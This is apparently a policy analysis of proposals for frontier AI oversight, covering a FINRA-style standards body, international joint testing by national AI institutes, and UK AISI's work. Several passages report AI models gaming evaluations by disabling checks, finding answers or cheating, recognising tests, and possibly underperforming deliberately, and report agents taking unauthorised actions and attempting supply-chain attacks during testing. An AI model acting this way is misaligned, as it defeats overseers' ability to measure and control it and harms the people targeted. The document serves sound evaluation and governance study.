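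Altman also told the Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Taken literally, this standard is unusable because no test can show that a risk is zero. Altman said OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. ABC News reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models in the previous week.

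### Does a network avoid the US objection?

On shared methods, OpenAI's proposal largely fits the US position. Its network would consist of national institutions that share best practices, which is the kind of cooperation Kratsios accepts. The United States already belongs to a similar network.

Accepting foreign evidence goes further, but the US need not give up any authority to do so. CAISI could decide case by case whether to rely on a British result. Problems would arise if US law attached consequences to such results. OpenAI wants to bar federal agencies from using frontier models that lack a "recognized safety evaluation", but does not specify who would recognise it. If foreign evaluations counted, a test in London could help a model qualify for US government use. Congress could accept that, or limit recognition to evaluations that CAISI has approved.

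The US objection applies in full when OpenAI moves from testing to limits on development. OpenAI hopes the network will eventually help governments assess whether others are carrying out agreed safeguards, and Lehane wants shared rules on when development should slow or stop. If a foreign institute found that an American model had crossed an agreed limit, Washington would face pressure to halt a US company's work on the basis of foreign evidence. Mint reports that Trump told the General Assembly he was "not going to stifle growth", so he would probably resist.

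Altman's US-led forum might appeal more to the administration, which also wants to set norms by exporting American AI. But for other countries, the forum has the same fault Kratsios finds in global bodies, because people they cannot vote out would have great influence over the rules.

Classification is also a practical obstacle in the United States. CAISI could exchange public methods with its partners, but it could not freely share the government's classified cyber benchmark or explain how a model had scored on it.

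## Google DeepMind's proposal and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wants AI developers to pay for a testing body that the US government oversees. He set out the idea on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. A month earlier Washington had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which Hassabis called "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a similar body without the government.

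### Which models the body would cover

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Its developer would be a "Frontier Lab", whatever its size or country and whether or not it published the model's weights. Everyone else, including most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Hassabis does not name the benchmarks or the threshold scores.

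Under Hassabis's plan, whether the rule applied to a model would depend only on the model's scores, so it could apply to a dangerous model from a small company. Anthropic's proposed law would exempt a developer below its financial thresholds, however capable its model.

A model's benchmark results determine whether it is covered, and those results depend on the effort that goes into the test. Hassabis told Axios that companies would value the frontier label for its prestige, which is plausible while review is voluntary. Once covered models have to pass a test before release, however, a developer has a reason to run the qualifying benchmarks with fewer attempts or a smaller computing budget and report a score just below the threshold. The body would therefore need to run these benchmarks itself or set strict rules for how developers run them.

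Hassabis also wants the body to update the thresholds as models improve, which could exempt dangerous models from review. If the threshold rose from 60 points in January to 75 in December, a model that scored 70 in December would be exempt, even though a less capable model that scored 65 in January would have needed review. The exemption might be reasonable for cyberattacks if defenders had by then repaired the flaws that a 70-point model can find. It is much harder to justify for biological weapons, because defences against a new pathogen are unlikely to improve that much in eleven months. A fixed threshold for each dangerous ability would avoid the problem.

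### Review before release

At first, developers would voluntarily share a frontier model with the body for up to 30 days before release, the same maximum as in Trump's June order. The body would write the test protocols and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security. It would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and check whether AI agents try to get around safeguards or deceive people. Hassabis also wants it to check whether developers follow some good practices, such as watermarking AI-generated images and keeping a model's written reasoning readable to humans.

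Once the protocol had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass it before release in the United States. Hassabis doesn't explain who would decide that the protocol was good enough, or by when. In *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), Yoshua Bengio accepts the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but asks for "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, along with independent audits. The request is reasonable, because the companies that pay for the body could benefit from a long voluntary phase. Congress could set a date for the compulsory phase to begin, or a measurable condition, such as two separate teams using the protocol reaching the same verdict on 19 of 20 models.

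Like the review in the June order, this one would come too late to prevent accidents during internal testing. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by former officials and policy researchers Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, proposes a remedy. Developers would commit money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that no company could quietly withdraw either.

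Hassabis expects the body to write the first tests in consultation with the developers and later to create its own "held-out" tests, which developers would not see in advance. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to do well on them without making it safer. For example, a model might refuse 99 of 100 published dangerous requests but only 70 of 100 new ones that are equally difficult. Chance would almost never produce so large a gap, so the developer has probably trained the model to recognise the published requests, and a regulator that used only those would judge the safeguards nearly perfect.

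Secret tests are harder for outsiders to check, though, and foreign institutes cannot repeat them. The tests may not stay secret for long, because sending questions to a model on the developer's servers may reveal them to the developer. Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every three months at first. If the body published each retired set of questions that was safe to disclose, outsiders could at least check old results.

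Some findings would be too dangerous to publish. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. They propose that the public see ratings, developers receive confidential findings, and cleared officials receive classified details. The boundaries between these tiers would be set before the first classified finding. A foreign regulator might then see only a rating, without the evidence behind it.

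### How FINRA works

Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning that its members fund it through fees and it writes and enforces rules for them. Nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public must belong to it. FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them.

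The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public regulator, supervises this work. FINRA must submit its rule changes to the SEC, which invites public comment and must approve most of them before they take effect. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

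Like FINRA, the body Hassabis proposes would be funded by industry and subject to federal oversight, and its rules would also be compulsory in a later phase. However, he doesn't name the agency that would supervise the body or require that agency to approve its rules. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members. In his essay, Hassabis promises only that the new body's board will include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, but he told Axios that independent members would be a majority.

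An AI body without a public supervisor would lack most of FINRA's authority. Congress made membership compulsory for brokers, whereas an AI developer could refuse to join or could leave after a bad result. No public official would have to approve the body's rules, and a company that failed a test could only appeal within the body or sue. The body could still have some power through contracts. Members could agree to pay a penalty for breaking the rules, and customers or insurers could insist on its certificate, although a developer that did not need those customers could ignore the body.

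### From the White House to an industry plan

Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and other developers, and support came quickly. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". According to Kahn, even David Sacks, who usually opposes anything like licensing, thought it was better than direct government regulation. Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The SEC would supervise the new body.

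Federal energy regulators supervise a private body that writes reliability standards for the electricity grid, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approves the rules of a private authority for horse racing. Congress passed a law to create each arrangement. Kahn overlooks these precedents in writing that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. The SEC's existing powers cover securities, so it would very probably need a new law before it could make AI developers obey such a body.

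Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. On 13 September, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing their own standards body. OpenAI confirmed the work two days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

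*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the authority's tentative name and reports that its standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of external auditors. The working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. Nobody had explained how the authority would enforce its standards.

In early December 2026 the authority still appears to be a plan. The launch date the companies hoped for has not passed, and any claim of a formal launch needs confirmation from them, such as a charter, a list of members or a named chief executive. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article of 2 December, reported no new laws and no real enforcement since Dario Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and is now Google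 DeepMind's chair. He intends to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that signatories of the White House Accord agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The companies may therefore choose their auditors before the authority meant to certify auditors exists.

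### Can the funders judge themselves?

The companies paying for the tests want their models to pass, which creates a conflict of interest. Nguyen and colleagues compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate the bonds the banks were selling. An agency that gave strict ratings risked losing business to a more lenient one.

FINRA's record is mixed. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Kahn also describes an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises firms on securities lawsuits. SLCG found at least 13 high-risk brokerages that it thought FINRA should have labelled "restricted", but FINRA labelled none in the first year it had that power. These examples are evidence of weak enforcement, but they do not prove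 that industry money caused it. They also suggest that having a public supervisor does not guarantee strict rules.

A single body with compulsory fees would avoid part of the problem with credit ratings, because developers could not shop around for a lenient evaluator. Voluntary funding is much weaker, because if three founders split the budget equally, one could leave after an unwelcome result and take a third of the money with it. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* asks whether a body that depends on the labs could ever tell them to stop. It probably could not keep doing that for long unless a law or a binding contract protected its income.

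Nguyen and colleagues propose that people without any industry funding write the definitions of "safe" and "tested", while developers pay for shared testing equipment. Institutions such as RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, would carry out the evaluations alongside civil rights groups. This division of work is a better protection than independent board members alone, and it is affordable because writing definitions costs far less than the computing power and staff for large-scale tests. ARI goes further and wants government to set mandatory standards, on the principle that those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them.

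### The charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he agrees AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies deciding what they are. In *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026), he calls for public, globally coordinated rules that governments write in consultation with industry.

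Hassabis's exemption partly addresses Gomez's complaint, since a company without a frontier model would not have to submit anything. But an exempt company could still lose business if large customers began to demand the authority's certificate. Competitors have abused private safety standards before. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote down a proposal to allow plastic conduit in the association's electrical code. The Supreme Court later held that competition law applied. Cohere has its own commercial interest because it competes with the three founders. Even so, giving smaller developers seats and publishing the reasons for each rule would address much of the complaint.

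Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is suspicious too. After Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" from competition law so that rivals could discuss certain safety matters, Ferguson replied in September that when companies ask for regulation and an exemption from competition law together, "all of my alarm bells go off". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving a personal opinion. It also reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver merely to talk about safety.

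American competition law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and developers who agree on a common test run much less legal risk than developers who agree to slow down together. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* draws a comparison with a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, in which the FTC and the Justice Department told companies they could generally share technical information about threats. The statement did not cover sensitive business information such as prices, output and strategic plans. By that reasoning, three developers could probably share a new jailbreak or agree on how to score a simulated cyberattack. If they agreed to delay their next models by three months, a court could treat the delay as an agreement between competitors to limit output.

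Hassabis's body would do both kinds of work, because he wants it to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers if the danger becomes serious enough. Supervision by a public regulator would matter a great deal, because a purely private AI authority could not count on protection from antitrust suits. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a Texas securities dealer sue the New York Stock Exchange for ordering its members to cut their direct wires to his firms, partly because the SEC had no power to review the order. In 1975 the Court rejected a challenge to the exchange's fixed commissions, which the SEC did have the power to supervise.

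For the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of competition experts considered agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities. Almost all opposed a special antitrust exemption from Congress, but many wanted official guidance. One thought a standard-setting organisation might work under existing law. Another cited a 1978 case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, so a sincere concern for safety is a weak defence for an agreement not to compete.

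The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* (aicentral). The Justice Department has offered to meet AI developers about specific concerns, and companies can ask it to review a planned collaboration. Holland & Knight notes that a law on joint research and production offers only partial protection. Official guidance would not bind private plaintiffs, some of whom have sued over an alleged slowdown. The founders could reduce their legal risk by starting with tests and incident reports and leaving any slowdown to the government.

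### Open models

Hassabis would apply the same rules to open-weight models as to closed ones. Most of the industry's biggest companies favour open models. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter supporting open models, which Cohere signed and Anthropic did not, as Nichols (2026) reports in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*.

Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open model to defend itself in July is the best recent evidence that open models are valuable. A defender can use an open model without needing the developer to grant permission or relax a filter. If testing delayed or prevented the release of such models, victims of an attack would have fewer tools.

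Hassabis worries that dangerous abilities will spread in the same way. He told Axios that within 18 months, open models that no government can control could have today's cyber abilities and far more serious biological and nuclear ones.

The same rules would affect open and closed models differently. Users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, so an evaluator has to test it without them to find out what the public could do with it. A closed model with the same dangerous ability might pass because its safeguards hold. The body could therefore block capable open models while approving equally capable closed ones, which would favour Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Blocking an open model may be the right decision if it can help build a biological weapon. For cyber abilities, the body should also measure how much the model helps defenders, or it will count only the risks of openness.

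### Where xAI, Meta and Nvidia stand

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only founders of the authority named in the reports. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes xAI, called Hassabis's essay "a thoughtful framework overall" and supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, but neither statement commits xAI to joining.

Meta's position is less clear. In July, Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reported that Mark Zuckerberg was working on his own memo. Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia have signed the White House Accord and so accepted outside auditors in principle, but none has publicly agreed to let a body founded by their competitors write the tests.

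Nvidia has been the most openly critical. In September Huang called predictions that AI could destroy humanity "irresponsible" and said they had no basis in science. He also argued that each company is responsible for releasing its products safely and that a coordinated pause is the wrong answer. Days later he told the journalist Ezra Klein that if the labs cannot make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down" (Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’*, 2026). Someone would still have to decide when a lab had failed, and without a common test each lab would judge itself. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so a slowdown could reduce its sales.

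### Reach beyond the United States, and the three proposals compared

In the compulsory phase, a Chinese or French developer would have to pass the American test before releasing a frontier model in the United States. Hassabis hopes that this would lead to shared international standards. Kahn compares the possible effect to drug regulation, where many countries rely heavily on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions. The rule would not cover a model that a foreign government built for its own military. It would also do little to stop people from downloading an open-weight model from servers abroad. Kahn reported in July that the Chinese model Kimi K3 almost equalled the best American ones.

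Other governments may not accept the results. Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to treat an industry-funded American body as an authority on international standards, and suggest reserving seats for allied governments. A private body could offer those seats more easily than one under the SEC, but a private body's certificate would carry less weight abroad.

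In July, Axios compared Amodei's proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration, Hassabis's to FINRA and Altman's to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The atomic agency comparison fits Altman's international forum better than OpenAI's plans for domestic law. The last row of the table describes the body the three companies are now planning together.

| Proposal | Who would write the rules | Legal force | Power to block a release | International reach |
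|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Congress and a federal agency | Compulsory | Yes, for the agency on stated grounds, with a court or an appeal as a check | Democracies with compatible standards; common tests for misuse and loss of control |
| OpenAI | Congress and CAISI, with the Appia Foundation writing criteria for assessors | Compulsory testing once CAISI has enough staff and expertise | No; CAISI advises and the developer decides | Linked national institutes that accept each other's evidence; a US-led forum |
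| Google DeepMind | A new standards body under federal oversight, with independent experts on its board | Voluntary at first, then compulsory | Not at first; later, a model that failed could not enter the US market | Any frontier model released in the United States; a starting point for shared standards |
| Planned Standards Authority | A private body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set up | None from government | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |

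## Joint testing by national AI institutes

All three developers want American tests to count abroad, or to match tests that other governments run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national testing bodies, has been working on matching tests across governments since November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network does not issue licenses, and its guidance is not binding.

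The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, chaired by the United States. In December 2025 its members met in San Diego, adopted the present name and made Britain the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI. The new name also suited Britain and the United States, which had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes that year.

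The US government can more easily support a network for measurement than one for safety. CAISI, the US testing centre, hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST says the "preliminary consensus" reached there reflects many of CAISI's own efforts, including its draft guidance on benchmarks. The US has therefore had a large part in writing the common method, although it rejects global rules for AI.

### What the members agreed

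UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, sets out the network's conclusions as eight principles. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they build or run it, and state that purpose in the report. They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, describe each evaluation separately, and write the main findings so that non-specialists can follow them. They should also fit the elicitation to the question, since some questions concern a model's best possible performance and others its performance in ordinary use.

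The remaining principles concern the quality of the evidence. Even an evaluation done with few resources needs checks, such as reading transcripts of what the model did. Evaluators should test under conditions that resemble real use and estimate the uncertainty of their results. They should also consider other languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in one language may fail in another.

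The principles are hard to object to, which helps explain how ten members with different policies could agree on them. But none of the principles sets a numerical requirement, such as how many attempts a model gets at each task. One evaluator could allow one attempt and another ten, and they could reach opposite conclusions about the same model while both complying, though they would have to disclose how many attempts they allowed.

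The members also listed five questions they had not settled. Three institutes published answers before the members met again in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises those answers.

| Question left open in San Diego | Answer offered by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Should evaluations start from a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm? | None announced |
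| What should evaluators do first when money and time are short? | France: identify the decision that the results will inform, and begin with light tests |
| What should evaluators share, and what should they withhold? | Canada: share as much as possible, but withhold dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None announced |
| How should evaluators test whole AI systems as well as models? | Singapore: build realistic environments, and measure how a system reached an outcome as well as the outcome |

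The first question matters most for frontier risk. Capability thresholds such as OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's depend on what a model would let someone do, which a benchmark score alone cannot establish. The theory of harm seems essential for a test that decides whether a company may release a model. Some members' doubts are understandable, since many other useful tests measure general ability rather than risk.

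Canada's answer is sensible but conflicts with the principle that others should be able to repeat a test. Institutes could share the withheld material with each other in confidence, but that would help only the participating governments.

### A guide to the easier tests

In Seoul the members also completed their first best-practice guide, on automated evaluations. In an automated evaluation, a program or another AI model grades the answers, usually to an existing set of questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science chose this topic because new third-party evaluators will probably start with this kind of evaluation.

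The guide excludes most of the tests on which a decision about a frontier model would depend. In agentic evaluations, such as a simulated attack on a corporate network, the model uses tools over many steps, and the guide leaves the special problems of these tests to other publications. It also excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way and so matter most for loss of control. Nor does it cover uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only, say, an internet search, and which provide some of the most direct evidence about biological weapons. Attacks on safeguards and the interpretation of results are also out of scope.

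Starting with the simpler tests is reasonable, and the members plan to focus on agents next. But for now, a regulator could follow the whole guide and still have no agreed way to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

### The joint exercises

The members have written guidance and practised testing together. In November 2024, the institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore led a pilot test of one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to invent answers instead of relying on a text it had been given. The pilot's purpose was to find out how institutes could test together, and none of the abilities tested was dangerous.

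The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards work across languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, with contributions from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The participants put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

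The safeguards' effectiveness depended on the language and the type of harm. Results also varied because AI judges and human reviewers were not equally reliable. The participants concluded that they needed translations adapted to each culture, better-tested instructions for the AI judges, and clearer guidelines for the human reviewers.

An AI judge that misses harmful answers can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of prompts in both English and Telugu, and the judge catches 90% of them in English but only 60% in Telugu. If the judge raises no false alarms, the reported rates are 18% and 12%. The model then appears safer in Telugu only because the judge reads Telugu less well than English. The network's guide now tells evaluators to check AI judges against human ratings on a representative sample, which in a multilingual test means a sample in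 every language.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The participants ran both open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. They focused more on problems of method than on the scores because agent testing was so new.

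UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* names nine participants in the third exercise, and the United States is not among them, although Japan AISI's announcement refers to ten countries. The Australian department does not list the United States for the second exercise either. The United States led the pilot and hosted the San Diego meeting, but it seems to have had little or no part in the practical work between the two.

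### Can two laboratories get the same answer?

To find out, two teams would have to run the same protocol on the same model, without consulting each other, and publish both scores. The pilot came closest, because several institutes worked on one model, but it did not cover dangerous abilities. The language exercise was designed to compare languages. When different people translate and grade each language, a gap between the French and Telugu scores could come from the model, the translation or the graders.

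A proper comparison would also need many more attempts than evaluators usually make. If a model's true success rate is 50% and two laboratories each make 100 attempts, their scores will often differ by 10 points by chance alone, and by more than 14 points about one time in twenty. Reducing that 14-point margin to 5 would take roughly 770 attempts at each laboratory. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts on its simulated corporate network, and if two laboratories each made that many, even a 40-point gap could be due to chance. At 100 million tokens per attempt, 770 attempts would use 77 billion tokens at each laboratory, so nobody is likely to replicate the hardest cyber tests this precisely.

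The British and US institutes have also tested models together outside the network's exercises. In December 2024 they published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before its release. The US institute used 40 public cybersecurity challenges, of which o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges, most of them private. o1 solved 36% of those at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, and the best comparison model solved 46%.

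The two results are compatible, since the tasks were different and a 10-point lead on 40 challenges amounts to only four challenges. Using two sets of tasks gave the institutes broader coverage, which can reveal strengths and weaknesses that one set would miss. That helps a government decide how worried to be, but it is much less useful to a developer who wants to know whether passing the US tests means passing the UK ones.

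In July 2026 the same two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its cyber abilities trailed those of the leading closed American models, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. The two governments can evidently still agree on a finding. But a joint finding can hide disagreement between the institutes, and future joint reports would be more informative if each institute committed to its own score before the two scores were published side by side.

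Shared software would remove some accidental differences between teams' tests. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing framework. Two teams using the same version can send prompts and record results in the same way. But they can also share a bug, in which case their results could agree and still be wrong.

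The exercises show that institutes can plan tests together, divide the work and find faults in their methods, but not yet that two laboratories working separately would reach the same conclusion about a model's dangerous abilities.

### Problems that common wording cannot fix

Even perfect agreement between laboratories would not prove that a test measures the right thing. NIST gives the example of judging a model's mathematical reasoning by its accuracy on mathematics problems, which may not be the same ability. Two institutes could get the same accuracy result and draw the same wrong conclusion about the model's reasoning.

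A model that has seen the test questions during training will score too high in every laboratory. If 20 of 100 questions have leaked, and the model gets all of those right and half of the rest, it scores 60% everywhere, although its real ability is 50%. Private questions, like the held-out tests Hassabis wants, reduce this risk, but the third exercise used public benchmarks.

Models can also find answers during the test. The network's guide mentions models that search for a benchmark's answers online, disable checks that would show their work has failed, or find solution files left in the test environment. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Evaluators can cut off the internet and scan transcripts for suspicious behaviour, but one team may check transcripts more thoroughly than another.

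The members agree that evaluators should match their elicitation effort to the question they are testing, but the institutes differ in staff, computing power and access to models. A team with a month and a version of the model without safeguards will probably elicit more of its capabilities than a team with three days and the public version, even if both follow the same instructions.

The rule against tuning and reporting on the same questions can leave too few questions for a precise score. As a starting point, the guide suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions to adjust prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the reported score. With 40 cyber tasks, that leaves only 8 to 12 for the score, and a model that solved 5 out of 10 could have a true success rate between about 19% and 81%. The guide allows other proportions and notes that the absolute number of questions is what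 usually matters, but evaluators with a small set of difficult tasks still have to choose between tuning well and measuring precisely.

Two laboratories may be testing slightly different versions of the same model. Companies that run open-weight models for customers sometimes store the weights with fewer digits to save money, or limit how much text a model can read at once, and either can change the score. The guide recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores, using an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions. So few questions can reveal only a severe fault. A model that is working properly and normally gets 80% right would get three or fewer out of five about a quarter of the time. Using the developer's scores as the reference also gives the developer some influence over a test meant to be independent.

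The network warned in July 2026 that a model can recognise a test without writing that it has done so, and that measuring this unspoken recognition is still an open research problem. It asks evaluators to report any signs of recognition and discuss how these might affect the result. If two institutes run the same test, the model could recognise it both times, and their matching results would then be no evidence of how it behaves in real use.

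These problems affect the four main dangers unequally. A high score on a cyberattack test is fairly strong evidence of ability if the evaluators have ruled out cheating and leaked answers, because the model then needs the ability to score well. A low score is weaker evidence, because poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance could also produce it. For loss of control, good behaviour in a test is the reassuring result, but it is also the result that becomes least reliable when a model recognises that it is being tested.

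### UK AISI's note on best practice

On 12 October 2026 UK AISI moved beyond testing to address how companies build models, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The paper follows the prime minister's commitment at the UN in September to work towards principles and standards for secure development. UK AISI argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage its risks, especially as dangers now emerge during development. It therefore sees an urgent need for technical practices and controls that work inside a developer's laboratory, before a model is ready to evaluate.

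UK AISI has been working on some controls of this kind. In July it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their models. It has also had to improve its own controls, because AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. It announced changes to the security of its tests on 1 October, and later investigated why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that others rely on). National institutes that test dangerous abilities evidently need containment standards as much as the companies do.

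The incident also led UK AISI to test models in simulations, where it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Other institutes could repeat a test like this, but it measures propensity, which the network's first guide does not cover.

UK AISI proposes to work with developers and others on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". It does not want to impose requirements on developers. Starting with best practice makes sense because practices for containing and monitoring large groups of agents are new, and a formal standard written today might lock in a method that fails within months. Developers also know details of their training systems that no outsider does.

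The approach is also diplomatically convenient, because the US government promotes industry-led standards and would find it much harder to support a British demand for compulsory rules. The note mentions CAISI as a partner, under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The practices "could later" become a standard, but no date or event obliges anyone to turn them into one, and until then a company can ignore them. Developers who help to write them may also prefer practices they already follow. UK AISI could reduce that risk by recording where its own experts wanted a stricter practice and why the group did not adopt it.

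### Expertise without legal power

UK AISI can test unreleased models only if their developers agree. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who think Britain can no longer take early access for granted.

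British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, but UK AISI wrote in September that Anthropic had told it no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as warning that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

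A British law could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain. It would not easily cover models that an American company was still training or using only internally, where UK AISI now sees risks emerging. It also could not protect a company from an American order. In June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and a developer subject to both such an order and the British law would have to disobey one government. Legal power would help Britain deal with reluctant companies, but if the United States itself were reluctant, Britain would need an understanding with Washington.

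The institute's work on standards depends less on early access than its testing does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, suggest it should help turn Inspect into the industry's standard tool and set requirements for British evaluation firms, which the national accreditation service could then certify. They also want more research on verification. They concede that some of this would take UK AISI beyond its current remit, and they worry about overstretching its technical staff.

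If early access stopped again, UK AISI could keep developing methods with open-weight models. In its 2026 tests, recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap is small enough for building tools and training evaluators, but if a danger first appeared in the newest closed models, British testers could not study it until months later.

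National institutes are still unusually well placed to help write standards. They see models from competing developers, whereas each company mostly sees its own, and they do not sell AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and think that a country outside the two AI superpowers can be an honest broker. An institute that relies on companies' goodwill for access to models may hesitate to criticise them, though UK AISI has published unwelcome findings about both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Such an institute also lacks legal power, which is a bigger problem once a standard exists, because it can advise developers to meet the standard but cannot compel them.

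## Formal standards bodies and the European Union's code of practice

Formal standards bodies have no more power than UK AISI to compel developers, but legislators often write their standards into law. For AI, the most important are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint committee on AI known as SC 42. Each country votes through its national standards body, which for the United States is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit. ANSI is also the committee's secretariat, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024).

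### From proposal to published standard

A project begins when a member proposes it. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must agree, and at least five must promise to send experts. Training material from Standards Norway, the Norwegian member of ISO, sets out the usual path:

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 |
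| Working draft | Experts write the text | No vote |
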